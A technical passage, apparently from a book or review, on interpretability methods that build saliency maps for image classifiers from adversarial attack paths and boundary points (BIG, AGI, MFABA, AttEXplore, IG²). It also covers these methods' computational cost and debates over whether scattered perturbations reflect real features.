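Suppose the output is x₁ × x₂, and the two pixels move from (1, 1) to (2, 2). The output rises from 1 to 4, so the pixels share 3 units of credit. The derivative with respect to each pixel equals the value of the other pixel.

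- **Straight path:** both pixels rise together, so each derivative goes from 1 to 2 and averages 1.5. The scores are 1.5 and 1.5.
- **x₁ first:** while x₁ rises, x₂ stays at 1, so x₁ earns 1. When x₂ rises, x₁ is already at 2, so x₂ earns 2.

Raising either pixel alone adds 1 to the output, but raising both adds 3, which is 1 more than the sum of their separate effects. The straight path splits this extra unit equally between the pixels, while the other path gives all of it to the pixel that moves last. Both satisfy completeness, which only requires the scores to add up to 3.

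Sundararajan and colleagues favour the straight path because it preserves symmetry. On this path, two variables get equal scores if the function treats them alike and they have equal values in both the baseline and the image. No other fixed path guarantees this for every function. Wang and colleagues use this result to argue against curved attack paths.

The argument is weaker for a path that depends on the function. If an attack starts at (2, 2) and lowers x₁ × x₂, the gradients are equal for both pixels, so it moves them equally and follows the straight line. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) proves more generally that if the function that guides the path is symmetric in two variables that start out equal, they stay equal at every step. Symmetry can still fail if one output guides the path and the method divides up a different one.

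### The nearest class boundary as a baseline

An adversarial image can replace the black image as the baseline. The baseline x′ is then x + δ, so the score of each value is −δ_i times its average gradient between the two images. The score still depends on the size of the perturbation, but a large change gets a small score if the output barely responds to it.

Sundararajan and colleagues had warned against using adversarial images as baselines. An adversarial image can have a score near zero for "elephant" because of a tiny, carefully designed perturbation, and the attributions may then show artefacts of that perturbation. They wanted a baseline with no signal, whereas an adversarial image of a sheep still looks like a sheep. The warning matters most if the scores are meant to measure contribution relative to an absence of information, and less if they are meant to show what separates this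 image from the nearest one that the classifier labels differently.

To address the second question, Wang and colleagues look for the closest image, by L2 distance, that the classifier labels differently, and make two maps from it. The boundary-based saliency map (BSM) is the gradient of the original class's logit at that point. Boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG) uses the point as the baseline for integrated gradients. BSM describes only one piece of the boundary. BIG follows a line that may cross several regions where a ReLU network is linear, and it weights each region's gradient in proportion to the length of the line inside it.

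The case for moving to the boundary depends on how much the gradient there differs from the gradient at the image. The difference was 8.48 on the standard ResNet50, 0.41 on the L2-robust one, and 2.25 and 1.61 on two models trained against L-infinity perturbations.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, this gap cannot exceed λ times the distance to the boundary. Their search found boundary points at an average distance of about 0.55 for the standard model and 2.6 for the L2-robust one. Dividing the average gaps by these distances gives about 15 for the standard model and 0.16 for the robust one, so the robust model's gradient changed roughly 100 times less per unit of distance. A boundary search therefore gains little for the robust model, and Wang and colleagues recommend ordinary gradient methods in that case.

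Finding the exact closest boundary point is computationally intractable for large ReLU networks. Wang and colleagues therefore ran PGD, its variant AutoPGD, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimizes the size of the perturbation together with the misclassification. They kept the closest point that changed the classifier's prediction. On the standard ImageNet model, the search found such a point for only 72.1% of images. For the rest, their software used the last PGD point, where the prediction had not changed, so more than a quarter of the maps for this model do not start from a boundary.

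### How BIG performed on ImageNet

The main test used 1,500 correctly classified photographs from a ten-class subset of ImageNet, each with a bounding box covering less than 80% of the image. "Positive score in box" is the share of all positive scores that falls inside the box. "Overlap" is the intersection over union (IoU) of the box and the pixels with positive scores. "Positive share" is the fraction of the total absolute score inside the box that comes from positive scores. Higher is better for all three.

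| Model and measure | BIG | BSM | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, positive score in box | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Standard, overlap | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Standard, positive share | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| L2-robust, positive score in box | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| L2-robust, overlap | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
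| L2-robust, positive share | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

BIG clearly put more of its positive score on the object in the robust model, but in the standard model it only matched SmoothGrad, which needs no boundary search. Wang and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad does well because averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image gives the gradient of a smoothed version of the classifier, which is closer to the gradient at the boundary. They recommend SmoothGrad when a boundary search would take too much computation.

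BIG's largest lead, on the positive share, is the least informative. An attack moves pixels in directions that lower the class score relative to other classes, so most movements back from the boundary raise it. This makes most pixel scores positive both inside and outside the box, whereas only about half of a plain gradient's scores are positive. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference point may account for part of this lead.

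BSM did no better than the plain gradient on any of these measures, despite the gap of 8.48 between the two on the standard model. Wang and colleagues conclude that a single piece of boundary is not enough. Alternatively, closeness to the boundary's gradient may have only a modest influence on overlap with an object. Across images, agreement between the two gradients correlated at 0.40 with the overlap measure and at 0.46 with the positive score in the box.

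### Adversarial gradient integration

BIG uses the attack only to find an end point and then draws a straight line back to the image. Adversarial gradient integration (AGI), which Pan, Li and Zhu, in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, introduced, adds up gradients along the route of the attack. For one rival class, it works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the rival's output, and move every pixel value by 0.05 in the direction that raises that output.
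2. Compute the gradient of the original class's output at the same point. Multiply it by the movement and reverse the sign, so that a pixel earns credit for lowering the original class's output.
3. Repeat until the classifier predicts the rival or the attack reaches its maximum number of steps.

AGI repeats this for several randomly chosen rival classes (20 in the main experiments) and adds up the scores. The reasoning is that softmax probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero. The gradient of the original class's probability is therefore the negative sum of the gradients for all the other classes, and explaining why the classifier labels an image "koala" amounts to explaining why it doesn't choose each of the other labels.

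The path depends strongly on the alternative class. For a photograph of a koala in a tree, the map against "toilet tissue" marked only the animal, while the map against "polecat" also marked part of the trunk. Pan and colleagues suggest that the classifier had learned that polecats do not live in trees. On Inception-v3, the insertion score improved from 0.408 with one alternative class to 0.532 with ten and 0.561 with twenty. The deletion score worsened slightly, from 0.043 to 0.048.

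Pan and colleagues also argue that the route is the shortest one in feature space, the space of activations in the layer just before the logits. The logits are a linear function of those activations, so the direction of steepest change in feature space is constant. Backpropagation translates this direction into pixel changes, but those changes do not generally move the activations in the same direction. Some features respond more strongly to pixel changes than others, which bends the route. Replacing each gradient with its sign bends it further. The experiments support a weaker claim, that a straight path between the same end points gave a more scattered map in the example they show.

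The steps are also large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 by 224 image by 0.05 gives a step with an L2 norm of 0.05 × 388 = 19. If the software applies the step after channel normalization, the norm is still about 4. Wang and colleagues found boundary points at an average distance of 0.55 on a standard ResNet50, so a single AGI step may go far past the nearest boundary. The gradient can change a lot within such a step, but AGI uses only its value at the start.

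AGI can also break symmetry, because the rival class's output determines the path and the original class's output determines the credit. If the original output is x₁ × x₂ and the rival's output depends only on x₁, the attack changes only x₁, so AGI gives x₁ all the credit.

### MFABA and the trapezoid formula

MFABA (More Faithful and Accelerated Boundary-based Attribution), the method with which Zhu and colleagues compared sign steps and L2 steps, adds up gradients more accurately. Write x^(j) for the image after j attack steps, and g^(j) for the gradient of the output L at that image. The score of value i is

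A_i = Σ_j ½ (g_i^(j) + g_i^(j+1)) × (x_i^(j+1) − x_i^(j)).

This is the trapezoid rule for approximating an integral. It multiplies each movement by the average of the gradients before and after the step, whereas a first-order sum uses only the gradient before the step.

Zhu and colleagues derive the formula from a second-order Taylor expansion, which corrects the linear approximation for curvature. The correction uses H, the matrix of all second derivatives, which would have over 22 billion entries for an image of 150,528 values. But it needs only the product of H and the step, which is approximately the change in the gradient from one end of the step to the other. The attack has already computed the gradient at the start of each step, so the correction adds almost no computation.

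In the two-pixel example, suppose an attack goes from (2, 2) to (1, 1) in a single step. The gradient at the start is (2, 2), so a first-order sum attributes a fall of 2 to each pixel, for a total of 4, but the output falls by only 3. The gradient at the end is (1, 1), and averaging the two gradients gives a fall of 1.5 for each pixel, which adds up to the correct total. Averaging is exact here because the gradient changes at a constant rate along the step. In a real network it is only approximate, but it is usually more accurate than using the starting gradient alone.

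Zhu and colleagues report that the error in the total fell from 0.261 to 0.012 for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR10, and from 0.102 to 0.042 on CIFAR100. For an EfficientNet on ImageNet, it fell from 0.021 to 0.012. The two 0.012 figures are identical to five decimal places, so one may be a copying mistake. The improvement is only in the total, which cannot show that the attack's path divides the credit well among pixels.

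MFABA makes an untargeted attack and stops as soon as the class changes, typically after 3 to 10 steps, so it is fast. Zhu and colleagues prefer its curved path to BIG's straight line because some points on the line have a lower loss than the original image, meaning the classifier is more confident of its prediction there. They show heat maps that look cleaner without these points. But dropping them leaves gaps in the line, so the scores no longer add up to the full change in output.

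### Changing the attack or its destination

AttEXplore also adds up gradients along an attack, but it chooses perturbations that tend to fool other networks too. It computes its gradients partly from versions of the image with altered frequency content. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* that the smallest perturbation may cross an accidental, rough part of one network's boundary, while perturbations that transfer between networks should cross a more general part.

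To test the effect of the attack, they changed it but added up the gradients in the same way. The insertion score on Inception-v3 was 0.406 with repeated sign steps and 0.534 with MIG, an attack that uses integrated gradients to choose each step and carries over part of the previous direction. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, switching to MIG raised the score from 0.356 to 0.498. For most attacks, scores were very similar across three random seeds.

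Transferability has a drawback when the aim is to explain one particular classifier. A perturbation that fools many networks is likely to change features they share. If this classifier relies on a watermark that the others do not use, pixel importance scores based on such an attack may be too low for the watermark.

IG² uses a different endpoint for the path. The analyst picks a reference image from another class, and gradient descent alters the original image until its deep features are close to those of the reference. This is nearly the same search as in LOTS, the face recognition attack behind *FAME*. IG² then adds up the gradients of the original class's output along the path, with the altered image as the baseline.

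Zhuo and Ge designed this route to avoid flat stretches. On a straight line from a black image, the class score may barely change for much of the way, while noisy gradients still add to the pixels' scores. They use the function max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at (3, 3) to illustrate another problem with straight lines. On the line from (0, 0), x₁ is always larger than x₂ − 1, so x₂ gets no credit. An attack starting at (3, 3) can lower the output by 1 using x₁ alone, but then has to lower x₂ as well, so both variables get credit. The photograph with two sheep is a similar case.

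They reject an ordinary PGD image as a baseline because it usually looks nothing like real data from the other class, and they argue that their own altered images stay close to such data. Their evidence is mostly visual, and the search does not force the altered image to look real. In their ImageNet test, IG² scored much higher than expected gradients, which uses real training images as baselines, when important pixels were added (0.656 against 0.557). When important pixels were removed, where a lower score is better, the two methods were nearly equal (0.115 against 0.116).

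### One loop for many methods

*ABE* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) puts these methods into a common software framework. At each step, an update rule sets a movement Δx, and the program adds Δx times the current gradient to the scores and moves the image by Δx. Equal steps along a straight line from a black image give integrated gradients, while attack steps give methods such as MFABA and AttEXplore. Users can supply their own update rules without rewriting the code that adds up the scores.

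*ABE* includes a proof that any update rule gives complete scores, but the proof treats the linear approximation at each step as exact. A single step from (2, 2) to (1, 1) in the two-pixel example is a counterexample, because the scores add up to 4 instead of 3. The result holds only when the steps are small enough, so an analyst who uses a new rule has to compare the total with the actual change in output.

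The framework classifies AGI as complete only locally. The attributions from each attack add up to approximately the change in the model's output along that attack's path. The final map sums the attributions from 20 paths with different end points, so its total does not match the difference in output between the original image and any one baseline.

Published scores for these methods depend heavily on how the researchers computed them. On Inception-v3, the plain gradient had an insertion score of 0.537 in the tests by Pan and colleagues and 0.533 in *ABE*, but 0.279 in the original MFABA tests and 0.198 in the 2024 AttEXplore tests. One possible reason is that some tests used absolute gradients and others used signed ones. A single sign step moves each value by the same amount against its gradient, so each value's credit is proportional to its absolute gradient. A map of absolute gradients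 should therefore score about the same as a very short MFABA path, while a map of signed gradients would rank half of the sensitive pixels last.

The scores in *ABE* fit this explanation. MFABA only narrowly beat the plain gradient, scoring 0.539 against 0.533 on Inception-v3 and 0.320 against 0.315 on ResNet-50. AGI, which takes much larger steps and combines many rival classes, scored 0.572 and 0.501 on the same networks. A short attack path seems to add little to a well-made gradient map, but a longer one can add more on some networks.

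### The choices that replace the baseline

Wang and colleagues write that BIG frees users from selecting a baseline, and Pan and colleagues make a similar claim for AGI. Users no longer have to pick a baseline colour, but other choices now determine where the path begins or ends.

The norm alone can change the scores completely. In the linear four-pixel example the gradient is constant, so each pixel's credit is its gradient times its movement. For the smallest perturbation under each norm, the credit divides as follows:

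| Norm that the attack minimizes | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 64% | 16% | 16% | 4% |
| L-infinity | 44% | 22% | 22% | 11% |
| L1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In each row, the credit adds up to the whole margin of 1, apart from rounding. All three rows use the same classifier and image, and each path is a straight line that ends exactly on the boundary. As with the product x₁ × x₂, completeness is not a reason to prefer one row over the others.

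The choice of attack also matters, because BIG starts from the boundary points the attack finds. In the search by Wang and colleagues, PGD found boundary points on a standard CIFAR10 model at an average distance of 0.412. Adding the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced this to 0.120.

The target class takes over some of the baseline's role, as the koala example shows. In IG², the analyst even chooses a specific reference image. Zhuo and Ge explain a handwritten 5 with references from classes 3, 6 and 9, and each reference makes different parts of the digit important.

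Methods also differ in when they stop. BIG looks for the closest boundary point, and MFABA stops at the first change of class. Some attacks used with AttEXplore continue after they succeed, to make the perturbation transfer better. When Zhu and colleagues raised the perturbation limit from 8 to 24, insertion scores rose in most cases, but the original AttEXplore's scores fell on convolutional networks.

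An adversarial baseline still has an advantage over a black one because it depends on the image and the classifier. The pixels of a black dog no longer score zero automatically. Some bias against black pixels remains, because if the attack would have darkened a black pixel, clipping leaves it unchanged and it scores zero.

The scores also divide up a different quantity. Suppose the logit for "sheep" is 12 in the original image and 9 at the boundary, where the logit for "cow" is also 9. BIG's scores add up to 3, the amount by which the attack lowered the sheep logit, and don't account for the other 9. If the attack had only raised the cow logit to 12, the scores would have added up to zero. Integrating the gradient of the margin between the two logits, instead of the gradient of the sheep logit, avoids this. The margin is zero at the boundary, so the scores add up to the original margin whichever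 logit changed.

### Where the gradient is zero

Integrated gradients can cross a flat region because the analyst fixes the path in advance. An attack follows the gradient, so it stalls where the gradient is zero.

The earlier example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), is flat at x = 2, so its gradient there is zero and a sign step has size zero. An L2 step would divide zero by zero, but software usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes this step zero too. The attack therefore stays at x = 2, whatever its budget and number of steps.

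All the attack-based scores then fail. BSM returns the gradient at x = 2, which is zero. BIG uses the original image as its baseline, so the difference x − x′ is zero. MFABA multiplies the gradient by the attack's movement, which is also zero. By contrast, integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 crosses the slope during the first half of its path, where the gradient is 1. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, the entire change in output.

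A random start sometimes helps. With a budget of 1.5, a start chosen uniformly between 0.5 and 3.5 lands on the slope one time in six. From there the attack can descend to x = 0.5, and adding up the gradients along a straight line back to the image gives x a score of 0.5. The other five times in six, the attack stays on the flat part.

In a classifier with several classes, another class's output may have a nonzero gradient even where the original class's output is flat. An attack on the margin, or one that increases another class's output as AGI does, can then change the input. But if the prediction changes at x = 1.2, the original class's output has not yet fallen, so a method that adds up only that output's gradients still gives x a score of zero. Integrating the margin's gradient would include the increase in the other class's output in x's score.

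An exactly flat output is probably rare in a large image classifier, but a nearly flat one can cause the same failure when rounding errors dominate the gradient. Rescaling can make the map from a stalled attack look ordinary. The analyst can detect the problem by checking, before rescaling, whether the image and the output changed during the attack.

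## What the method costs in computation

On a 224 by 224 image, a ten-step attack takes about as much computation as running the classifier 30 times, while covering the pixels one at a time takes 50,176 runs. The attack needs less computation because a single backward pass gives the derivative for every pixel.

### Why one backward pass is enough

In the forward pass, the network computes its output through a long series of simple operations, and the software stores the intermediate results. The backward pass goes through the same operations in reverse and calculates how strongly the output depends on each result.

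For y = (x₁ + x₂) × x₃ at the point (1, 2, 4), the forward pass computes the sum, 3, and then the product, 12. The backward pass computes the derivative of y with respect to the sum, which is 4, and with respect to x₃, which is 3. Increasing x₁ or x₂ increases the sum by the same amount, so the derivative with respect to each is also 4. The backward pass therefore computes the derivative for the sum once and uses it for both inputs. In an image classifier, it likewise does the calculations for the later layers once and uses the results for all 150,528 pixel values.

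Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved in 1983 that, for a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, computing the derivatives with respect to all inputs takes at most five times as many operations as computing the function, however many inputs there are. Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022) prove the same limit for programs that also use ReLU in *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation*. ReLU has no derivative at zero, so software assigns one, usually 0.

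The number five comes from the operations that take the most computation, such as multiplying two numbers. The forward pass does one multiplication. The backward pass does four more operations, a multiplication and then an addition for each of the two factors. The addition is needed because a factor may affect the output by several routes. *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs* (2018) likewise divides the total into one part for the function and up to four for the backward pass.

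In practice the multiple is usually lower, and *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts it at two to three. In a timing test on a physics formula with 50 variables, computing the gradient this way took 1.96 times as long as computing the formula, while estimating the gradient by changing the variables slightly took 28.6 times as long.

The research group Epoch AI found that, during the training of deep networks, a backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. In the backward pass, most layers need two calculations, each taking about as much computation as the layer's forward pass. One gives the derivatives for the layer's weights, and the other gives the derivatives to pass back to the previous layer. An attack doesn't change the weights and needs only the second calculation, so its backward pass should take about as much computation as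 a forward pass if the analyst switches off the weight derivatives.

The counts below conservatively assume that a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes. Each attack step then takes the equivalent of three forward passes, and ten steps take 30. Skipping the weight derivatives would reduce the total to about 20.

These figures are for the gradient of a single output. Attacks that need separate gradients for several classes take more computation because each gradient needs its own backward pass. If *DeepFool* compares the predicted class with ten rival classes, one step takes one forward pass and 11 backward passes, or 23 forward-pass equivalents. AGI needs two gradients per step, so ten steps for each of 20 rival classes take 1,000 forward-pass equivalents.

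### Counting passes for one image

Without a backward pass, an analyst could estimate the gradient by slightly changing one pixel value at a time and rerunning the classifier. A colour image would need 150,529 forward passes, including one for the original. The estimate would also be less accurate because, as *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) explains, a very small change increases the rounding error and a larger one makes the linear approximation worse.

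Occlusion usually covers all three colour channels together, so single-pixel occlusion needs 224 × 224 = 50,176 passes. A 16-pixel patch that moves 8 pixels at a time has 27 positions in each direction, or 729 in total. The table compares these counts with those of other methods. The settings for RISE, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and the 32-pixel patches come from Fel and colleagues' experiments.

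| Method | Forward-pass equivalents |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 to 3 |
| Plain gradient | 3 |
| Attack, 10 steps | 30 |
| Occlusion, 32-pixel patches without overlap | 49 |
| Integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, 100 gradients | 300 |
| Occlusion, 16-pixel patches moved 8 pixels at a time | 729 |
| *FAME*, 500 steps | 1,500 |
| RISE, 6,000 masks | 6,000 |
| Occlusion, single pixels | 50,176 |
| Numerical gradient | 150,529 |

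LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP need at least one forward pass per sample. An image with 64 segments has 2⁶⁴ combinations of visible and hidden segments, or more than 10¹⁹, so these methods can test only a tiny fraction of them. Finer segments raise the minimum number of samples, because an ordinary linear regression with one coefficient per segment needs at least as many samples as segments. For single pixels, that would again mean more than 50,000 passes.

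How much computation the attack saves depends on the resolution of the map. It needs far less computation than fine occlusion or RISE, but not much less than occlusion with 49 large patches.

### Measured running times

Fel and colleagues timed their verification-based method, EVA, against ten others on an Nvidia P100 graphics processor (GPU). The table shows some of their results, as the number of seconds taken to generate 500 explanations on handwritten digits or CIFAR10, or 100 on ImageNet.

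| Method | Digits (500) | CIFAR10 (500) | ImageNet (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | – | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Occlusion | 0.04 | 1.13 | 4.97 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.77 | 7.19 | 8.39 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.91 | 9.07 | 9.63 |
| RISE | 2.26 | 20.5 | 1,215 |
| EVA | 1.29 | 12.7 | 6,454 |
| Greedy-AS | 335 | 4,618 | 180,056 |

The last figure for Greedy-AS comes from the paper's appendix. The main results give 18,005 seconds, which looks like the same number with its final digit missing. If so, Greedy-AS took about 30 minutes per ImageNet image rather than three minutes.

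The comparison did not include an ordinary attack, but the plain gradient's running time gives a rough estimate for one. Computing ten gradients for each of the 100 ImageNet images would take about 3.6 seconds, slightly less than occlusion with 49 patches. This agrees with the pass counts, which are 30 for the attack and 49 for occlusion.

Running time is not always proportional to the number of passes. On ImageNet, integrated gradients computed 100 gradients per image but took only 23 times as long as the plain gradient, probably because the GPU processed many of them together. RISE took 145 times as long as integrated gradients, although it needs only 20 times as many passes.

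The face recognition timings for *FAME* show a larger mismatch between the number of passes and the running time. Zhang and Günther explained 700 pairs of photographs with each method, one pair at a time. *FAME* took 2,116 seconds, less than six times Grad-CAM's 366, despite needing hundreds of times as many passes. Loading images and other fixed work probably took up most of Grad-CAM's time. CorrRISE, a version of RISE for faces, took 7,426 seconds with only 500 masks per pair, so its implementation was probably inefficient.

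### Where an attack becomes expensive

*FAME* with 500 steps takes 50 times as much computation as a ten-step attack. Zhang and Günther ran it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50 and measured total running times from 308 to 9,552 seconds (almost ten seconds per image), depending on the number of steps.

The maps had largely settled by 75 to 200 steps, so stopping there would cut computation by 60% to 85%. Larger steps and a stopping rule based on the loss could cut it further.

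Scoring regions multiplies the computation. A search that halves the budget range ten times and runs a 100-step attack each time needs up to 1,000 gradients per region, or 3,000 forward-pass equivalents. Scoring all 64 squares of an 8 by 8 grid would take 192,000 forward-pass equivalents, and measuring the outside norms as well would double that. Comparing one region with 99 other placements of the same mask would take 300,000, or about six minutes per image at the speed of the ImageNet gradients in the timing table. That is acceptable for a single important case but not for a large dataset.

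Greedy-AS repeats such measurements for thousands of random regions. Fel and colleagues say that one explanation can require more than 50,000 attacks. They also tested a version that scores each region by how far an attack can lower the margin within a fixed budget, without searching for the minimum norm. This reduced the ImageNet time from 180,056 to 26,762 seconds. The insertion and deletion scores hardly changed, but the inside norm rose from 0.612 to 0.752, which is worse. A fixed budget is therefore a reasonable way to save time when the analyst needs only a ranking of regions, not the norms.

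Verification can be fast on small networks. EVA computes one bound for the whole image and one for each cell of a 12 by 12 grid, 145 in all. On handwritten digits, with a five-layer network, it was faster than RISE and about 260 times faster than Greedy-AS. On ImageNet it took about 65 seconds per image, even though that version samples most of the network instead of verifying it.

### MFABA's hundredfold speed-up

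MFABA saves time by stopping early, usually after 3 to 10 steps. According to Zhu and colleagues, integrated gradients needs 30 to 200 points along its path. They report that MFABA is more than 101 times faster than the state of the art, but they measured that speedup against BIG, which also needs a boundary search, not against ordinary integrated gradients.

The table gives the number of images that each method processed per second on an Nvidia RTX 3090.

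| Dataset and network | MFABA | Integrated gradients | BIG | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet-50 | 137.0 | 24.6 | 1.35 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR100, ResNet-50 | 162.7 | 24.3 | 1.36 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 51.6 | 6.8 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 40.0 | 10.4 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The 101-fold figure compares MFABA's speed with BIG's in the first row. MFABA was only about four to eight times faster than integrated gradients. That speedup is still useful, and it is roughly what would be expected from the pass counts, since MFABA takes ten steps and integrated gradients uses 40 to 80 points.

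Part of the measured speed-up also came from larger batches, because Zhu and colleagues processed as many images at once as the GPU could hold and MFABA needed less memory per image. The table leaves out the plain gradient, which needs fewer passes than MFABA and had nearly the same insertion scores in the *ABE* tests.

### Batches and memory

An attack on one image has to run its steps one after another, because each gradient is computed on the image as changed by the previous step. Integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE can process many altered copies of the same image in parallel. The attack's speed advantage is therefore smaller when a user is waiting for a single map and the GPU has spare capacity.

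The analyst can run the attacks for many images, regions or random starts in parallel as a batch. Some will finish earlier than others, and removing these from the batch avoids wasted passes. If finished attacks stay in the batch, they keep changing images that have already crossed the boundary, unless the software freezes them.

The backward pass also needs more memory than a forward pass, because the software has to keep the intermediate results until the backward pass has used them. In the worst case, the storage grows in proportion to the number of operations, according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*. Occlusion and RISE can discard each layer's results as soon as later layers no longer need them.

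If memory runs out, the analyst can use smaller batches or checkpointing, which *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes as trading computation for memory. With checkpointing, the software stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the others during the backward pass. Recomputing each missing result once adds at most one forward pass, so an attack step would take up to as much computation as four forward passes instead of three. Taking more steps does not require more memory, because the software can discard the stored results after each step.

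### Access to gradients

These savings depend on access to gradients, which usually requires the network's weights and code. An analyst using an online service that returns only class scores cannot run a backward pass. Estimating the gradient numerically would take 150,529 queries per step, or about 1.5 million for ten steps. Occlusion, RISE, LIME and sampling versions of SHAP need only the scores and take far fewer queries. The analyst could instead attack a similar network whose weights are public, but the map would then describe that network.

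The method needs the weights and a usable derivative for every operation between the pixels and the output. If the software rounds pixel values before passing them to the network, for example, the derivative of the rounding is zero almost everywhere, and so is the input gradient. The analyst would have to start the attack after the rounding step.

### Choosing the cheapest adequate method

The plain gradient saves computation when there are thousands of images to screen, or when the network is almost linear around each image, as L2-robust models tend to be. One gradient gives the first-order estimate of the minimum norm for every region at once, which takes three forward-pass equivalents for the 8 by 8 grid instead of 192,000. Masked attacks can then check the few regions with the most interesting estimates.

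Grad-CAM takes about as much computation as the plain gradient, or less, because its backward pass stops at the last convolutional layer. It is enough when the analyst only wants to know roughly which part of a picture produced a high score. Covering a large region and running one forward pass tests whether the prediction holds without that region. This is a more direct test than an attack, although the result depends on the replacement colour.

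An attack of 10 to 20 steps is a good choice when the analyst has the model's weights and wants fine detail or a perturbation that changes the prediction. RISE and fine occlusion need much more computation at that resolution. An attack that starts from the unaltered image also computes the plain gradient in its first step, so the analyst can save that map without extra computation and check whether the remaining steps changed it.

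## When the perturbation misses the object

On an ordinary classifier, an attack on a photograph of a sheep usually changes the grass and sky as well as the sheep, and the map of the changes looks like noise. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether such a perturbation shows the object. They used a ResNet50 to generate perturbations for 200 ImageNet photographs, then had another network, VGG-16, classify the magnified perturbations as if they were pictures. VGG-16 picked the class of the original photograph out of 20 in 4.5% to 5.5% of cases, depending on the attack, while guessing would give 5%. The test is harsh, because a perturbation could cover the sheep without looking like one, but the result fits what people see in unblurred maps.

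### Why the changes scatter

Elliott and colleagues discuss two causes. The simpler one is that many tiny changes add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues explained with their linear model. Suppose each of the 150,528 values in a photograph has a gradient of 0.01. Changing one value by 1/255 moves the margin by 0.00004, but changing all of them by 1/255, each in the harmful direction, lowers the margin by 5.9. The background gets a large share of the change because it usually has most of the pixels, even if each background pixel matters less than a pixel on the sheep.

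The other cause is that a small change to the image can grow at every layer, because each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. If a change grows by half at each of 19 layers, it ends up about 2,200 times as large. Few directions grow this fast, but an optimizer searching for the smallest successful change tends to find them, and the pixels they change may not be on the object. Engineers try to limit this effect, called exploding gradients, during training, but it can still occur when someone attacks the finished network.

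### Noise or hidden evidence

The scattered changes lower the margin, so the classifier is sensitive to them on this image. Researchers disagree about whether the pattern means anything beyond that.

*SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduced the averaging method of that name, suggests that the noise in gradient maps may be "essentially meaningless local variations in partial derivatives". Training rewards a network for correct outputs but does not require its derivatives to vary smoothly. Sarpong and Commey describe a related effect, gradient shattering, in which a deep network's gradients change so quickly from one input to the next that they resemble white noise. On this view, the scattered pixels are artefacts that the analyst should average away.

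In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued instead that large image datasets contain patterns that people cannot see but that predict the class well, and that classifiers rely on these patterns for their accuracy. If so, a scattered map could be accurate but hard to read. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether the noise in such maps reflects real features of the model or the limits of the attribution method.

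Unlike an artefact, a hidden feature should recur when the analyst repeats the attack on a slightly different copy of the image, and it should help classify images that the analyst did not attack.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the prediction about other images. They altered images until a network assigned them a wrong class, relabelled them with that class and trained a new network on the result. The new network classified ordinary photographs much better than chance, so perturbations across a dataset contain patterns that predict the class. But the test pools thousands of images, so it cannot show which pixels in a single map belong to such a pattern.

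In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built a dataset in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image has one block above another. One block contains a handwritten digit, which determines the class, and the other contains a square with two diagonals, which is unrelated to the class. The digit is randomly placed in the top or bottom block. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit.

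Shah and colleagues argue that the gradients mark the square because other images in the dataset have a digit in that position, an effect they call feature leakage. An ordinary network has to respond to digits in either position, so drawing a faint digit over the square could well change its output. If so, the gradient there correctly measures sensitivity and is not the artefact it appears to be. It misleads only someone who reads it as the square's contribution to this prediction. The same may be true of much of the scatter in photographs. A patch of grass may contain no evidence for any class, yet adding faint evidence for "cow" there would still affect the output.

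Shah and colleagues also tested gradients on real photographs. They trained a new network on only the highest-scoring pixels of each image, then did the same with the lowest-scoring pixels. If gradients mark informative pixels, the network trained on the highest-scoring pixels should be more accurate. It consistently was for robust models, but the results varied for ordinary ones. A small network for house numbers passed the test at every level, but some other models failed badly. The test measures which pixels are informative to a new network, and the original network may have used others.

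### Averaging over networks and over images

Averaging can reveal structure that is hard to see in a single perturbation. Menn and colleagues used 270 networks to attack ten slightly noisy copies of each photograph, then averaged the 2,700 perturbations. The object's shape appeared in the average, often with light and dark reversed, because an untargeted attack weakens features already in the image. People shown only the averaged perturbations from one of the attacks chose the correct class from 20 options 80.7% of the time.

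The averaged perturbations also lowered accuracy more than those from one ResNet50. Menn and colleagues scaled all perturbations to the same size and tested them on four networks, whose average accuracy on the original images was 81.8%. The ResNet50 perturbations lowered it to 63.3%, and the averaged ones to 13.2%. However, that ResNet50 was only one of the four test networks, so the comparison largely measures how well a perturbation transfers to other networks.

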